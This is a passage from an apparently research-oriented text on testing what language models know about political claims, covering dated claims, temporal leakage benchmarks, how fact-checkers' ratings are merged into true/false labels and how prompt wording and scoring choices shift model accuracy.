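Dating claims only helps if models use the dates. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this with TimeStress, a set of 2,003 well-known facts that were true for a limited period, such as Barack Obama's presidency or Beirut's membership of the Ottoman Empire. Each fact was true for more than three years. Each also stopped being true before 2021, so all the models could have learned about the whole period in which it was true.

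The researchers attach a date to a question and its answer, as in "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama". They measure the probability the model assigns to the answer, then do the same with a wrong date, such as 1998. The model succeeds if it assigns the answer a higher probability with the right date. Each fact has about 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones on average. The dates are years, months or single days, and the researchers compare only dates of the same kind.

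Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 18 openly available models from 2024, with between 450 million and 70 billion parameters. The five best won 72% to 83% of their comparisons, so they clearly had some information about when things happened. But Gemma 2 27B won every comparison for only about 6% of the facts, the highest share of any model, and most of the others did so for no more than 2%.

A fact counts toward the 6% only if the model gets every comparison right. With 11 right and 74 wrong dates, a fact involves roughly 270 comparisons, so a model that got each one right with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, would have a perfect record on only about 7% of the facts. The 6% therefore doesn't mean that models misdate 94% of what they know.

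The kind of mistake is more worrying, because some errors fall well outside the period rather than near its beginning or end, where one would expect them and where people make them too. The researchers looked at facts on which a model won at least 95% of its comparisons and measured how far the wrongly preferred dates were from the middle of the period. In 28% of these errors the distance was at least the full length of the period, and in 9% it was at least three times that length. For Obama's eight years in office, the second group would include a year like 1988.

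The models also often failed to apply what they knew about a fact to a different kind of date. Even when one of the five most reliable models made no mistakes on a fact with one kind of date, such as years, it failed with another kind, such as months, in 38% of cases on average. If something was false throughout 1998, it was also false in November 1998, but explaining this in the prompt reduced the failures only to 32%.

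These models were fairly small by current standards, and Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared probabilities instead of reading the models' answers. But the facts were popular, which should have made the test easier than one about, say, a state's crime rate in 2019. Adding "in September 2019" to a claim makes the question fair, but a researcher can't assume that a model will take the date fully into account.

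### Answering as of a past date

Another approach, suggested by PolitiFact's timing rule, is to tell the model to answer as if it were the day of the statement. The model would then have to ignore everything it learned about later events. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, also called ExAnte, to test whether models can do this. They call it leakage when later knowledge gets into the answer.

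One of their four tasks uses about 300 events from 2007 to 2022 that nobody could have predicted, such as disasters and election results. The researchers first check that the model knows the date of the event. Then they tell it to assume that today is a week, a month or a year before the event and ask for the event's exact date. If the model answers correctly, it has leaked knowledge from after the assumed date. The table shows how often this happened when the prompt only set the assumed date, and when it also included an instruction not to use later information.

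| Model and prompt | One week before | One month before | One year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, date only | 67.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o, with instruction | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date only | 60.3% | 34.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instruction | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, date only | 97.4% | 96.6% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instruction | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

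The instruction had almost no effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Leakage fell sharply, to 20.0%, 7.1% and 3.8%, when the researchers prompted the model to check its first answer for later information and try again.

The questions are slightly odd because they describe the event as having already happened. The paper's example is a question about when the cruise ship Costa Concordia "ran aground off Italy, causing 32 deaths". A model that relies more on the question's wording than on the imaginary date will answer it. The example also sets the imaginary date at January 28, 2012, two weeks after the ship ran aground, so the correct answer wouldn't be a leak. This is presumably a mistake in the paper's table and not in the data.

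A second task avoids the odd phrasing. The model forecasts the share price of a large technology company a year ahead, and the researchers count a leak if the forecast is suspiciously close to the real price. With only the date in the prompt, GPT-4o leaked in 87% of the cases where it knew the price. Adding the instruction cut this to 7%, but it also made the forecasts useless as estimates of what a sensible person would have predicted at the time. Their average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491.

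Newer models still leak. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test about events with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the imaginary date was one day before the event, the three models leaked in 44% to 50% of cases. When it was 30 days before, the rate fell to 7% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but was still 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

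The wording and position of the date instruction also affect leakage. Ding and colleagues found less leakage with "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than with "Assume today is May 1, 2009", though both set the same limit. They also found less when the limit came before the question than after it. They conclude that models react to the phrasing and have no reliable way to check whether a fact is too recent.

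So they trained two small Qwen models to do that checking. GPT-5.4 wrote critiques of sample answers, pointing out which facts came after the date in the question, and the small models learned to write similar critiques. Leakage on the questions about events fell from 76.8% to 0.8% in one model and from 69.8% to 5.8% in the other. These figures may overstate the method's benefit, since a model that refused to name any date would have zero leakage. On a task where the models had to state facts about a subject as of a past year, the smaller model's leakage fell only from 21.8% to 14.0%, though its accuracy rose a little.

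Telling a model to answer as of the day of a speech is least reliable when researchers want to separate a political claim from a fact-check published soon afterwards. Greenberg's article on Haley's Boeing claim, for instance, appeared only two days after the speech. It is safer to choose claims whose answer has not changed since the day of the statement, because then it doesn't matter if the model uses what it learned later.

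### Time frames for statistical claims

Even a dated claim can leave unclear which years to compare. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) includes the relevant years in its reference answers. It pairs 287 claims about statistics, collected from 38 fact-checking organisations, with 400 series of yearly figures on subjects such as emissions, population and national income. One group of annotators read the fact-check for each claim and marked the relevant series and years, with reasons. A second group saw only the claim and the marked figures and gave a verdict. One possible verdict is conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, because a politician can often find a pair of years that makes a weak claim look good.

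One of the claims, made by Boris Johnson in 2021, is about Britain's greenhouse gas emissions and economic growth. The annotators marked the years 1990 to 2020. Gemini 2.5 Pro also started at 1990, a common baseline for climate claims, but it stopped at 2019 and found that the figures supported Johnson. The fact-checkers had objected to stopping at 2019 because the 2020 figures were available by 2021, and leaving them out ignored the effect of the pandemic.

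Strong and Vlachos score the choice of years by overlap, dividing the number of years in both ranges by the number in either. For Johnson's claim, Gemini would get a nearly perfect 0.97 (30 out of 31), even though its choice misses the fact-checkers' whole objection, so the error has to be caught at the verdict stage. GPT-4.1 gave the right verdict on 65% of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 63%, although both could consult the figures.

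TSVer is a test with supplied evidence, but its time frames would also be useful in a test from memory. Each gives a start year and an end year, which the usual fact-check record lacks and a researcher could write into the claim. Strong and Vlachos had to fill in some missing details themselves, working out claim dates from the articles and adding the country in square brackets where the claim didn't name one.

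### Labels that change as evidence arrives

Xu and colleagues deal with changing evidence by giving a claim several labels. Their benchmark, LiveFact, starts with 737 news events from November 2025. For each event, they collected what a search could find up to three days before the headline, up to the day of the headline, and up to three days after it. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about the events. People then checked the claims and decided what a careful reader could conclude from the evidence at each stage.

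| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The day of the headline | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

Over 2,000 claims moved from "ambiguous" to a firm answer within three days, and only about a hundred more did in the next three.

The researchers score each reply against both the claim's final label and the label that fits the evidence so far. With the earliest evidence, GPT-5.2 matched the final label for 48% of the claims and the label for that stage for 81%, because it usually answered "ambiguous" when the evidence was inconclusive. Llama 3.3 70B matched the final label for 45% but the label for that stage for only 24%, because it kept choosing "real" or "fake" without enough evidence. GPT-5.2's 81% is slightly below the 84% that a model would get by always answering "ambiguous". On macro-F1,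 which doesn't reward giving the same answer every time, GPT-5.2 scored 0.64, the best of the 18 models at this stage.

Nobody said these claims in public, and the evidence consists only of page titles, sources and dates. But the design follows PolitiFact's timing rule more closely than a single permanent label does. For Yan's claim, it would give one label for September 2020 and another for May 2021, and keep both.

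Adding such dates to an existing dataset is much harder. Lu and Setiawan tried to do this for AVeriTeC, the 2023 collection of claims with evidence from the web. Of 5,565 pieces of evidence, they found a reliable publication date for only 2,232, and 419 of those dates were later than the claim. For another 2,252 they had only the date on which an archive saved a copy, and for the rest they had no date. An archive copy saved before the claim proves that the page already existed, but if the copy was saved later, the page could have first appeared before or after the claim.

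### What a dated test item should state

The table fills in the necessary details for the invented unemployment claim and for Yan's.

| Detail | Unemployment | Laboratory origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, with its period | In September 2019, US unemployment was at its lowest in about 50 years. | The virus that caused the pandemic from 2019 on is man-made. |
| Said on | October 10, 2019 | September 15, 2020 |
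| Fact-check published | October 14, 2019 | September 16, 2020 |
| Version of the verdict | As first published | With the editor's note of May 17, 2021 |
| Latest evidence considered | September 2019 figures | May 2021 |
| Label on that evidence | True | Unsupported and in dispute |
| What could change the label | A revision of the statistics | New evidence about the origin |

The question to the model should match the label. For the first claim, the researcher can simply ask whether the statement is true. For the second, the researcher would have to ask what the evidence available by May 2021 supported, and rely on the model to ignore later evidence. If the test accepts only "true" or "false", it is better to drop the second claim.

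The other two dates belong to the test run, because they change each time somebody uses the item. The researcher should record the exact model version, its stated cutoff, the day of the test and the full prompt, including any date it gives the model and where that date appears. Moving the same sentence from the start of the prompt to the end can change the answer.

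## Turning a fact-checker's verdict into true or false

Many memory tests ask a model whether a statement is true or false, but PolitiFact's editors choose among six ratings on the Truth-O-Meter. Researchers usually pick a cutoff on this scale and count everything above it as true. This can be misleading because the editors weigh several things at once, and a statement can do well on one of them and badly on another.

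### What goes into a rating

| Judgement | What the editors consider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal accuracy | Whether the words are correct as they stand | Haley said that Obama's labor board "sued" Boeing, but nobody had filed a lawsuit |
| Missing context | Whether the speaker left out something important | Donald Trump said he had won environmental awards, without saying what for |
| Misleading implication | Whether the statement suggests more than it says | Obama's job figures were right, but he may have been taking credit for them |
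| Strength of support | Whether the speaker has evidence | A blog said that scientists had engineered the coronavirus, and offered nothing to show it |
| Ridiculousness | Whether the claim is absurd as well as wrong | Rick Perry said in a 2012 debate that Obama "is a socialist", which got a Pants on Fire |

Ridiculousness is the easiest of these to deal with. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that a Pants on Fire statement is no more false than a False one, and that the lower rating only adds that the claim is ridiculous. A model could know every relevant fact and still be unable to tell which of the two ratings the editors chose, so researchers lose very little by merging them.

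The other judgements are harder to separate, because the editors publish only the result of weighing them together. Adair, who created the Truth-O-Meter, has since agreed "to an extent" with critics who call such ratings subjective. He wrote for the Duke Reporters' Lab that reducing a complex fact-check to a rating like Half True is subjective, though he still considers it a service to readers.

### Accurate statements rated Half True

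Suppose a governor says, "Our state has added 100,000 jobs since I took office," and the figure is right. PolitiFact has rated many claims like this Half True because they implied that the speaker deserves credit for the jobs. A model that answers "true" is right about the figure, so it is unclear what, if anything, it has got wrong.

The model might know the job figures but not that economists think governors have only modest influence over employment, which the editors considered important. It might know both things but take the sentence literally, as a statement about the number of jobs, in which case it has made no factual mistake. Or it might know nothing about the state and be guessing. In all three cases, the model gets a point only if the researcher counts Half True as true.

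The model that took the statement literally answered the question it was given, whether the statement is true, while PolitiFact's editors answered a broader one, whether it would leave listeners with an accurate picture. A researcher could test that broader knowledge directly, for example by asking the model how much a governor can do to create jobs. Another way to separate the two questions is to score veracity and context coverage separately, as VeriTaS does.

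Real claims are often harder to classify than the governor's. Trump said, "I've won awards on environmental protection". According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, PolitiFact rated this Half True because he had once won an award for giving away a site in New York State where he never built a golf course. The Washington Post gave it four "Pinocchios", on a scale of one to four for misleading statements. A model that had learned about the donated land could reasonably answer "true", because there was an award, or "false", because one award for giving away a site doesn't amount to a record of protecting the environment.

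### The burden of proof

PolitiFact expects people who make factual claims to have evidence for them. Its journalists try to verify a claim themselves, but Adair wrote that "the burden of proof is on the person making the statement". This rule makes sense for a news organisation. Without it, a politician could make up accusations that nobody can disprove, and fact-checkers could only say that they don't know.

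The rule causes trouble when researchers turn the ratings into labels, because a low rating can mean either that the evidence contradicts a claim or that the speaker has no good evidence for it. The Truth-O-Meter has no rating for "unproven", so the label alone doesn't show which the editors meant. For example, the blog post about an engineered virus kept its False rating in 2021 only for lack of evidence.

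Unlike PolitiFact, some fact-checkers, such as Snopes, have a separate rating for unproven claims. In April 2021 Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated the same claim False and cited Snopes's article. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 13 pairs like this and attributed them to timing, since the later article can draw on newer information. The rating scales may also have contributed, because PolitiFact's scale has no Unproven rating.

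A model that answers that nobody has established whether such a claim is true may describe the evidence accurately and still lose the point. The rule can even produce contradictory labels. Suppose one senator says that the president privately approved a deal, another says that the president never did, and neither offers evidence. PolitiFact could justifiably rate both statements False, even though one of them must be true. A model that accepts one and rejects the other then gets at most one point, and only a model that rejects both gets full marks.

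Researchers can avoid some of this by checking in the article whether the journalist found evidence against the claim or just found none for it. Claims of the second kind need a label such as "unsupported", and if a test has no such label, it is better to leave them out.

### Merging six ratings into two

LIAR-New, the collection of later PolitiFact statements that Pelrine and colleagues built, shows how much the dividing line matters. Its 1,957 statements have these ratings:

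| Pants on Fire | False | Mostly False | Half True | Mostly True | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | 1,067 | 237 | 147 | 99 | 48 |

Nearly everyone would put True and Mostly True on one side and the three lowest ratings on the other. That leaves Half True, which a researcher can count as true, count as false or drop:

| Half True | Items labeled "true" | All items | Share labeled "true" | Accuracy of always answering "false" |
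|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as true | 294 | 1,957 | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| Counts as false | 147 | 1,957 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Dropped | 147 | 1,810 | 8.1% | 91.9% |

The number of Half True statements happens to equal the number of True and Mostly True statements combined, so counting Half True statements as false rather than true halves the number of "true" items.

How a researcher treats Half True statements can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. For example, a model might know every fact in the dataset and take statements literally enough to answer "true" to all 147 Half True ones. Its accuracy is 100% if Half True counts as true or if the researcher drops those statements, but 92.5% if Half True counts as false. In that case, a program that always answers "false" also gets 92.5%. Macro-F1 separates the two, at about 0.81 for the model and 0.48 for the program, but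 the model's macro-F1 would be 1 under either of the other treatments.

A stricter researcher could also drop Mostly True and Mostly False, since both are mixtures by definition. This gives the cleanest labels but leaves 48 true statements and 1,426 false ones, so only 3.3% are true. Each mistake on a true statement then changes the model's accuracy on true statements by about two percentage points.

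A model's dividing point between true and false may also differ from the researcher's. When Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4 score LIAR's statements from 0 to 100 and treated everything above 50 as true, its accuracy was 64.9%. They then used a separate part of the dataset to find the best dividing point, 71, which raised accuracy to 68.2% without any change in what GPT-4 knew. The higher dividing point worked better because GPT-4 had given middling scores to many statements that counted as false.

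Reducing the six ratings to two labels also loses information. RoBERTa, the smaller model in the same study, was slightly better at telling true from false when the researchers trained it on all six ratings and merged its answers into two labels afterwards. Its accuracy on LIAR was 64.7%, compared with 63.5% after training on two labels, and training on six ratings also gave better results on LIAR-New. Whichever rule researchers use for the main score, they should keep the original ratings in the dataset so that others can try a different rule.

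### How often fact-checkers agree

If verdicts serve as the answer key, it matters whether different fact-checkers reach the same ones. Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker in *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), using statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Thales Lelo (2023) compared five Brazilian organisations during Brazil's 2022 election. The table gives their results as summarised by Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues in *FACTors* (2025), together with those from Lee and colleagues' comparison of PolitiFact and Snopes.

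| Study | Overlapping claims or fact-checks | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lim | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 | 521 (70%) |
| Lelo | 142 | 97 (68%) |

The rates are surprisingly similar given the different countries, scales and methods. The seriousness of the remaining third depends mostly on how a researcher treats neighbouring ratings.

An early draft of Lim's study reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", which the press reported with some amusement. Poynter (2017) checked the draft's own tables and found no such case. No statement that one site rated entirely true had received either of the two worst ratings from the other.

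The opposite verdicts appeared when Lim merged each scale into two halves, with Half True and Two Pinocchios both on the true side. In four cases PolitiFact chose Mostly False and the Post chose Two Pinocchios, which are neighbouring ratings on Lim's five-point conversion but fall on opposite sides of the dividing line. Glenn Kessler of the Post said there was a "fuzzy line" between two Pinocchios and three. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, thought that Two Pinocchios could correspond to either Half True or Mostly False. A benchmark with two labels turns these small differences into opposite verdicts, as the draft did.

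Merging ratings can also hide disagreement. Michelle Amazeen, a communications researcher, had earlier found that fact-checkers were highly consistent about television adverts from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, but her method treated all degrees of inaccuracy the same. She told Poynter that she did this because the two scales matched so poorly, with One Pinocchio not consistently corresponding to Mostly True. Her results therefore differ from those in Lim's draft partly because they grouped the ratings differently.

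#### Why the ratings differ

The study by Lee and colleagues is the most useful here because they looked into the reasons. They used software to find pairs of claims with similar wording among more than 22,000 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact had published between 2016 and August 2022. Only about 6% of either site's articles had a match. After counting Pants on Fire as False, they examined the 228 matches with different ratings by hand:

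| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a label that PolitiFact doesn't have, such as Miscaptioned or Satire | 98 |
| The two sites focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One site said Unproven and the other said False | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

Some of these disagreements are only apparent. For example, Snopes rated as true the claim that five people died in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and PolitiFact rated as false the claim that only one person died that day. The software had matched two different claims, and their verdicts are compatible.

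Benchmark builders have more reason to worry about differences in focus. Both sites checked the claim that members of Congress gave themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022, and both found that members' salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for running members' offices had gone up. These ratings would count as different answers in a test with six labels but as the same answer in a test with two.

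Lee and colleagues conclude that the two sites agree almost completely, with one real conflict in 749 claims. This seems fair for the sites' reporting but too generous for an answer key, which contains only the labels, without the reasoning. When they merged the ratings into true and false, agreement rose only from 70% to 74%, probably in part because labels such as Miscaptioned fit neither category.

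The one real conflict between Snopes and PolitiFact concerns a 2014 newspaper column in which Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose his citizenship and face deportation. Both sites checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False. Even if a model could reproduce the column word for word, its score would depend on which site's verdict the researcher had used.

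#### Firm at the ends, loose in the middle

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* found the same pattern when it compared the Post's and PolitiFact's ratings of Trump's statements. The two agreed almost perfectly on statements PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the number of Pinocchios the Post gave to Half True statements looked random. Across all the statements both had rated, the correlation was only 0.45, partly because the Post's data left out everything milder than two Pinocchios, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. Most ratings that differed were one category apart, and only six were two apart.

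According to Lee and colleagues, Lim's published study also found that fact-checkers agreed well on obvious truths and falsehoods but less on ambiguous claims in between. This is the best argument for dropping Half True from a two-label test. Counting it as true or false puts the dividing line next to the rating fact-checkers agree on least. But without Half True, the test covers fewer of politicians' accurate but misleading statements.

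All these studies depend on claims that two organisations both chose to check. Such claims are probably more prominent than average and may be more clear-cut, so agreement on other claims could be lower.

FACTors, the dataset by Altuncu and colleagues, contains 118,112 fact-checks in English from 39 organisations. Of these, 7,327 overlap with another organisation's work, and they cover 2,977 different claims. Those claims make up under 3% of all the claims in the dataset, so even in a dataset this large, researchers can rarely check one organisation's label against another's.

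Altuncu and colleagues did not publish an agreement rate, and calculating one from their data would take some care. They converted every verdict to one of six categories, such as "partially true", "misleading" and "unverifiable". Of the fact-checks, 72,309 had short verdicts that were easy to interpret. A language model that was about 85% accurate in testing labeled the other 45,800 or so, and people reviewed the 1,564 labels about which it was least confident. If the model labeled two fact-checks of the same claim, and its errors were independent, both labels would be right only about 72% of the time. That is close to the agreement rates in the table above, so the model's errors could easily explain some of the apparent disagreement between fact-checkers. The software that matched the claims will have made some mistakes as well.

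### Whether agreement answers the critics

Some critics object to rating political statements at all. Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler made the best-known case in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). They argued that fact-checkers choose statements unsystematically, treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and judge predictions and disputed claims about causes. They attributed these habits to a naive belief that political facts are unambiguous. Someone who believes this will see a politician with a different interpretation as wrong or lying, although the two sides may legitimately disagree about what the facts are.

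Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that fact-checking is flawed but valuable to the public, and that its flaws do not justify giving it up. Her main evidence was the consistency she had found between organisations. If their methods were as arbitrary as Uscinski and Butler suggested, newsrooms working separately should not keep reaching the same conclusions.

In a reply the same year, Uscinski argued that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since journalists with similar political views could agree because of those views. He also thought Amazeen had overlooked the difference between verifiable facts and claims about causes or the future.

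He is right that agreement can't prove a verdict correct. PolitiFact and Snopes read the same official statistics, and sometimes each other's articles, as the DMX case shows, so their verdicts aren't fully independent. But shared politics is a weak explanation for much of their agreement. For example, anyone can look up whether Congress raised its own pay. Shared politics is a more plausible explanation for agreement on claims that depend on interpretation, but fact-checkers agree less on those. A 2015 study by Morgan Marietta and colleagues, summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

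Someone building a memory test can avoid much of this argument by choosing the claims carefully. Vlachos and Riedel left predictions and causal claims out of their first dataset, and splitting compound statements addresses another objection. Amazeen's evidence supports cautious use of the remaining claims. It suggests that fact-checkers can reliably tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. But she treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, so her results don't show that the Truth-O-Meter's six ratings are equally reliable.

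### Keeping more than two labels

Another option is to keep more of the scale and give partial credit for near misses. *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) collects 150 statements that fact-checkers examined between January 2024 and January 2025. PolitiFact supplied 111, and the rest came from CNN, the Washington Post and Snopes. The five labels run from True to False; 42 statements are labeled False, and each of the other labels has 27. The labels are much more balanced than in LIAR-New, so a model gains little by always answering "false".

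The researchers number the labels from 1 (False) to 5 (True) and square the distance between the model's answer and the correct one. For a False statement, answering Mostly False gives an error of 1, and answering Mostly True gives an error of 9. They average these errors, so a lower score is better. This removes the sharp cutoff that caused the problem in Lim's draft, because a disagreement between neighbouring ratings now counts as a small error anywhere on the scale.

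Scoring by distance also rewards caution. A program that answered Half True to all 150 statements would have an average penalty of 2.2. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, averaged 2.3 when given only the statement, and that figure covers just the 89 statements it rated. Chowdhury and colleagues also report a version of Cohen's kappa that takes distance into account. The program would score 0 on this measure, while Gemini scored 0.43, which means its ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' verdicts more than chance would predict. A researcher who uses a scoring rule based on distance should always report a second measure like this.

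The numbering also treats all the steps between ratings as equal. But the difference between True and Mostly True may be a missing detail, while the difference between Half True and Mostly False can change the whole impression. Combining the four publishers' ratings requires deciding which Truth-O-Meter rating matches a given number of the Post's Pinocchios, a conversion that Holan and Amazeen both found doubtful. Only 14 of the statements came from the Post, so the conversion can't affect the results much.

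FACT5 lets models answer Unverifiable, but none of its statements has that label, and the researchers leave such answers out of the average. They reason, sensibly, that insufficient evidence isn't a position between true and false. But models then get no credit for recognising that a claim is unproven, so the difficulty with the burden of proof remains.

### When models disagree about the labels

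Language models also have trouble with the boundaries between labels. In 2026, Lenz, which runs a fact-checking platform, asked five leading models to judge 1,000 claims from its users. The first version of the study, *Beyond Benchmarks* by Lenz's chief executive (Jordanov, 2026), reported that the models disagreed on 67% of the claims. Lenz has an interest in this result, since people have more need of a fact-checking service if a single chatbot's answer is unreliable.

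The models had to choose between True, Mostly True, Misleading and False. They were given no definitions of these labels and could not explain their answers. Simon Willison, a software developer, looked through the data and posted an example in *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, an online discussion of the study. The claim was "All almonds are grown in the U.S. state of California." Four models answered False, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered Misleading.

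The claim is false, because other countries grow almonds too. But California grows so many that a person might well call the claim misleading, and Willison thought that answer could be defended if the model could add an explanation. Both models rejected the claim, though with different labels, and nothing in their answers suggests that they had different information about almonds. Jordanov argued that any split meant at least one model was wrong, because only one of the four labels could be correct for each claim. That argument fails if a claim can be both false and misleading.

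In August, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) published a revised study with new claims and newer models. They replaced Misleading with Mixed and Mostly False, defined all five labels in the prompt, and let the models give reasons. The models still disagreed on 63% of the 997 usable claims, but the researchers also reported how far apart the answers were:

| Largest gap between any two of the five models | Share of claims |
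|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One category, such as True and Mostly True | 40% |
| Two categories | 12% |
| Three categories | 8% |
| True and False | 3% |

When the models disagreed, their answers were usually only one category apart. Their pattern of disagreement also resembles that of human fact-checkers. All five models agreed about half the time when at least three chose True or False, but only 5% of the time when at least three chose Mostly True.

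The models also have different habits in using the labels, which becomes clear when the neighbouring categories are added together:

| Model | True | Mostly True | Both | Mostly False | False | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 51% | 20% | 71% | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41% | 26% | 67% | 14% | 14% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 7% | 67% | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 32% | 28% | 60% | 16% | 11% | 27% |
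| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 14% | 73% | 7% | 18% | 25% |

Gemini chose True almost twice as often as Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity. When True and Mostly True are counted together, the gap between them shrinks from 28 percentage points to 7. The two models may not have accepted the same claims, but the similar totals suggest that much of the difference is in when they choose Mostly True instead of True. In a memory test that uses the full scale, a model that favors True as Gemini does could lose points on every Mostly True statement, however much it knew.

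The remaining disagreement is harder to explain, because on 23% of the claims two models were at least two categories apart even though all five could search the web. The study has no human verdicts, so it can't show which models were right, and the web access makes it a weak test of what the models remember. Each model also judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

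Even a split between True and False can come from a claim's wording. For the claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world," Gemini answered True, Claude Fable 5 and Grok answered Mostly True, and GPT-5.6-Sol and Sonar answered False. The models may have had different information about particular countries' laws, or they may have disagreed about whether slavery is "illegal" in a country that no longer recognises ownership of people but has never made it a crime. Jordanov and colleagues published the models' reasoning along with their verdicts, so readers can check which it was.

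## How the model is asked and how its answers are scored

In 2023 Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the statements in LIAR-New in two ways. When asked for a truthfulness score from 0 to 100, GPT-4 put 71% of the statements on the correct side of the scale. When asked for a 0 or 1, it got 81% right. The model, statements and labels were the same both times, so even with clear, dated claims and sensible labels, a test result depends on how the researcher words the question and counts the replies.

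### True or false, a score, or the full scale

Pelrine and colleagues used three short prompts. Each asked GPT-4 to rate the truthfulness of a statement without explaining, but they allowed different replies:

| Permitted reply | Accuracy on LIAR | Accuracy on LIAR-New | Macro-F1 on LIAR-New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100, dividing line at 50 | 64.9% | 71.3% | 0.605 |
| 0 to 100, dividing line at 71 | 68.2% | – | – |
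| 0 or 1 | 66.5% | 81.2% | 0.688 |
| 0, 1, or 0.5 if uncertain (0.5s left out) | 82.2% | 92.3% | 0.768 |

A score from 0 to 100 contains more information than a 0 or 1, but the researcher has to choose the cutoff above which a claim counts as true. The best cutoff on LIAR was 71, though small differences had little effect. In repeated runs, the best cutoff for the test statements was between 62 and 67, and using 71 instead lowered performance by at most one percentage point. The best cutoff also depends on the model, and for the older GPT-3.5 it was 50. Researchers should choose it on a separate set of claims, because choosing it after seeing the test results would make the model look better than it is.

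Many of the errors come from scores near the middle of the scale. Removing the LIAR-New statements that GPT-4 had scored from 49 to 51 raised its accuracy from 71.3% to 81.1%. A score of 50 is close to no judgment, but using a cutoff still means counting the statement as true or false.

With the full rating scale, researchers don't need a dividing line unless they merge the ratings. In *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024) compared the scale with other formats on LIAR. When GPT-4 gave a score from 0 to 100, it was on the correct side of the dividing line for 67.0% of statements and matched the exact rating for 28.6%. When the prompt listed PolitiFact's six ratings with their definitions, the figures were 65.5% and 26.6%, so the definitions didn't help. A choice of "correct",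 "incorrect" and "somewhat true/somewhat false" did much worse, at 40%, probably because the answer key had only two labels and neither matched the middle option.

If malformed replies are marked wrong, a test measures how well a model follows the format as well as what it knows. DeVerna and colleagues asked models to choose from PolitiFact's six ratings plus "Not Enough Information" and received 1,035 malformed replies, 675 of them from the smallest Llama model. They used GPT-4o mini to extract the intended ratings, then checked 109 of these by hand and found no errors.

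### Reasons, versions and repeated questions

Asking for reasons before the score usually improves accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on LIAR rose from 64.9% to 68.4% when it wrote an analysis first. A later version of GPT-4 was 64.9% accurate when it explained before giving the score and 62.9% when it explained afterward. The longer replies raised the cost of a run on LIAR-New from about $5 to $34. In a memory test, a gain of this kind means only that the model makes better use of the facts it has stored.

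Changing the model version can matter more than changing the prompt. With the 0-or-1 prompt, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 66.5% on LIAR and the June version scored 56.0%. Pelrine and colleagues thought that asking for reasons made the results more stable, because the June version still scored 64.9% with that prompt. But Rivera and colleagues got only 57.3% with the same version and prompt. In their test, 22% of the replies contained no number, so the two teams may have handled missing answers differently.

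Even the same version of a model can change its answer. Pelrine and colleagues ran GPT-4 on LIAR ten times with the temperature, a setting for randomness, at zero. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the scores for five statements varied by more than 50 points. At a temperature of 1, the scores for 40 statements varied that much. A single run is usually enough to estimate average accuracy, but not to decide whether the model knows a particular fact.

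### Naming the speaker

A speaker's name can supply missing context, but it also lets a model judge the politician instead of the statement.

For most of the possible ratings, LIAR lists how often each speaker received each one. This "credit history" considerably improved earlier classifiers, but Pelrine and colleagues left it out because it reflects which statements PolitiFact chose to check. A program that relies on it may do well on those statements but badly on the politician's other statements.

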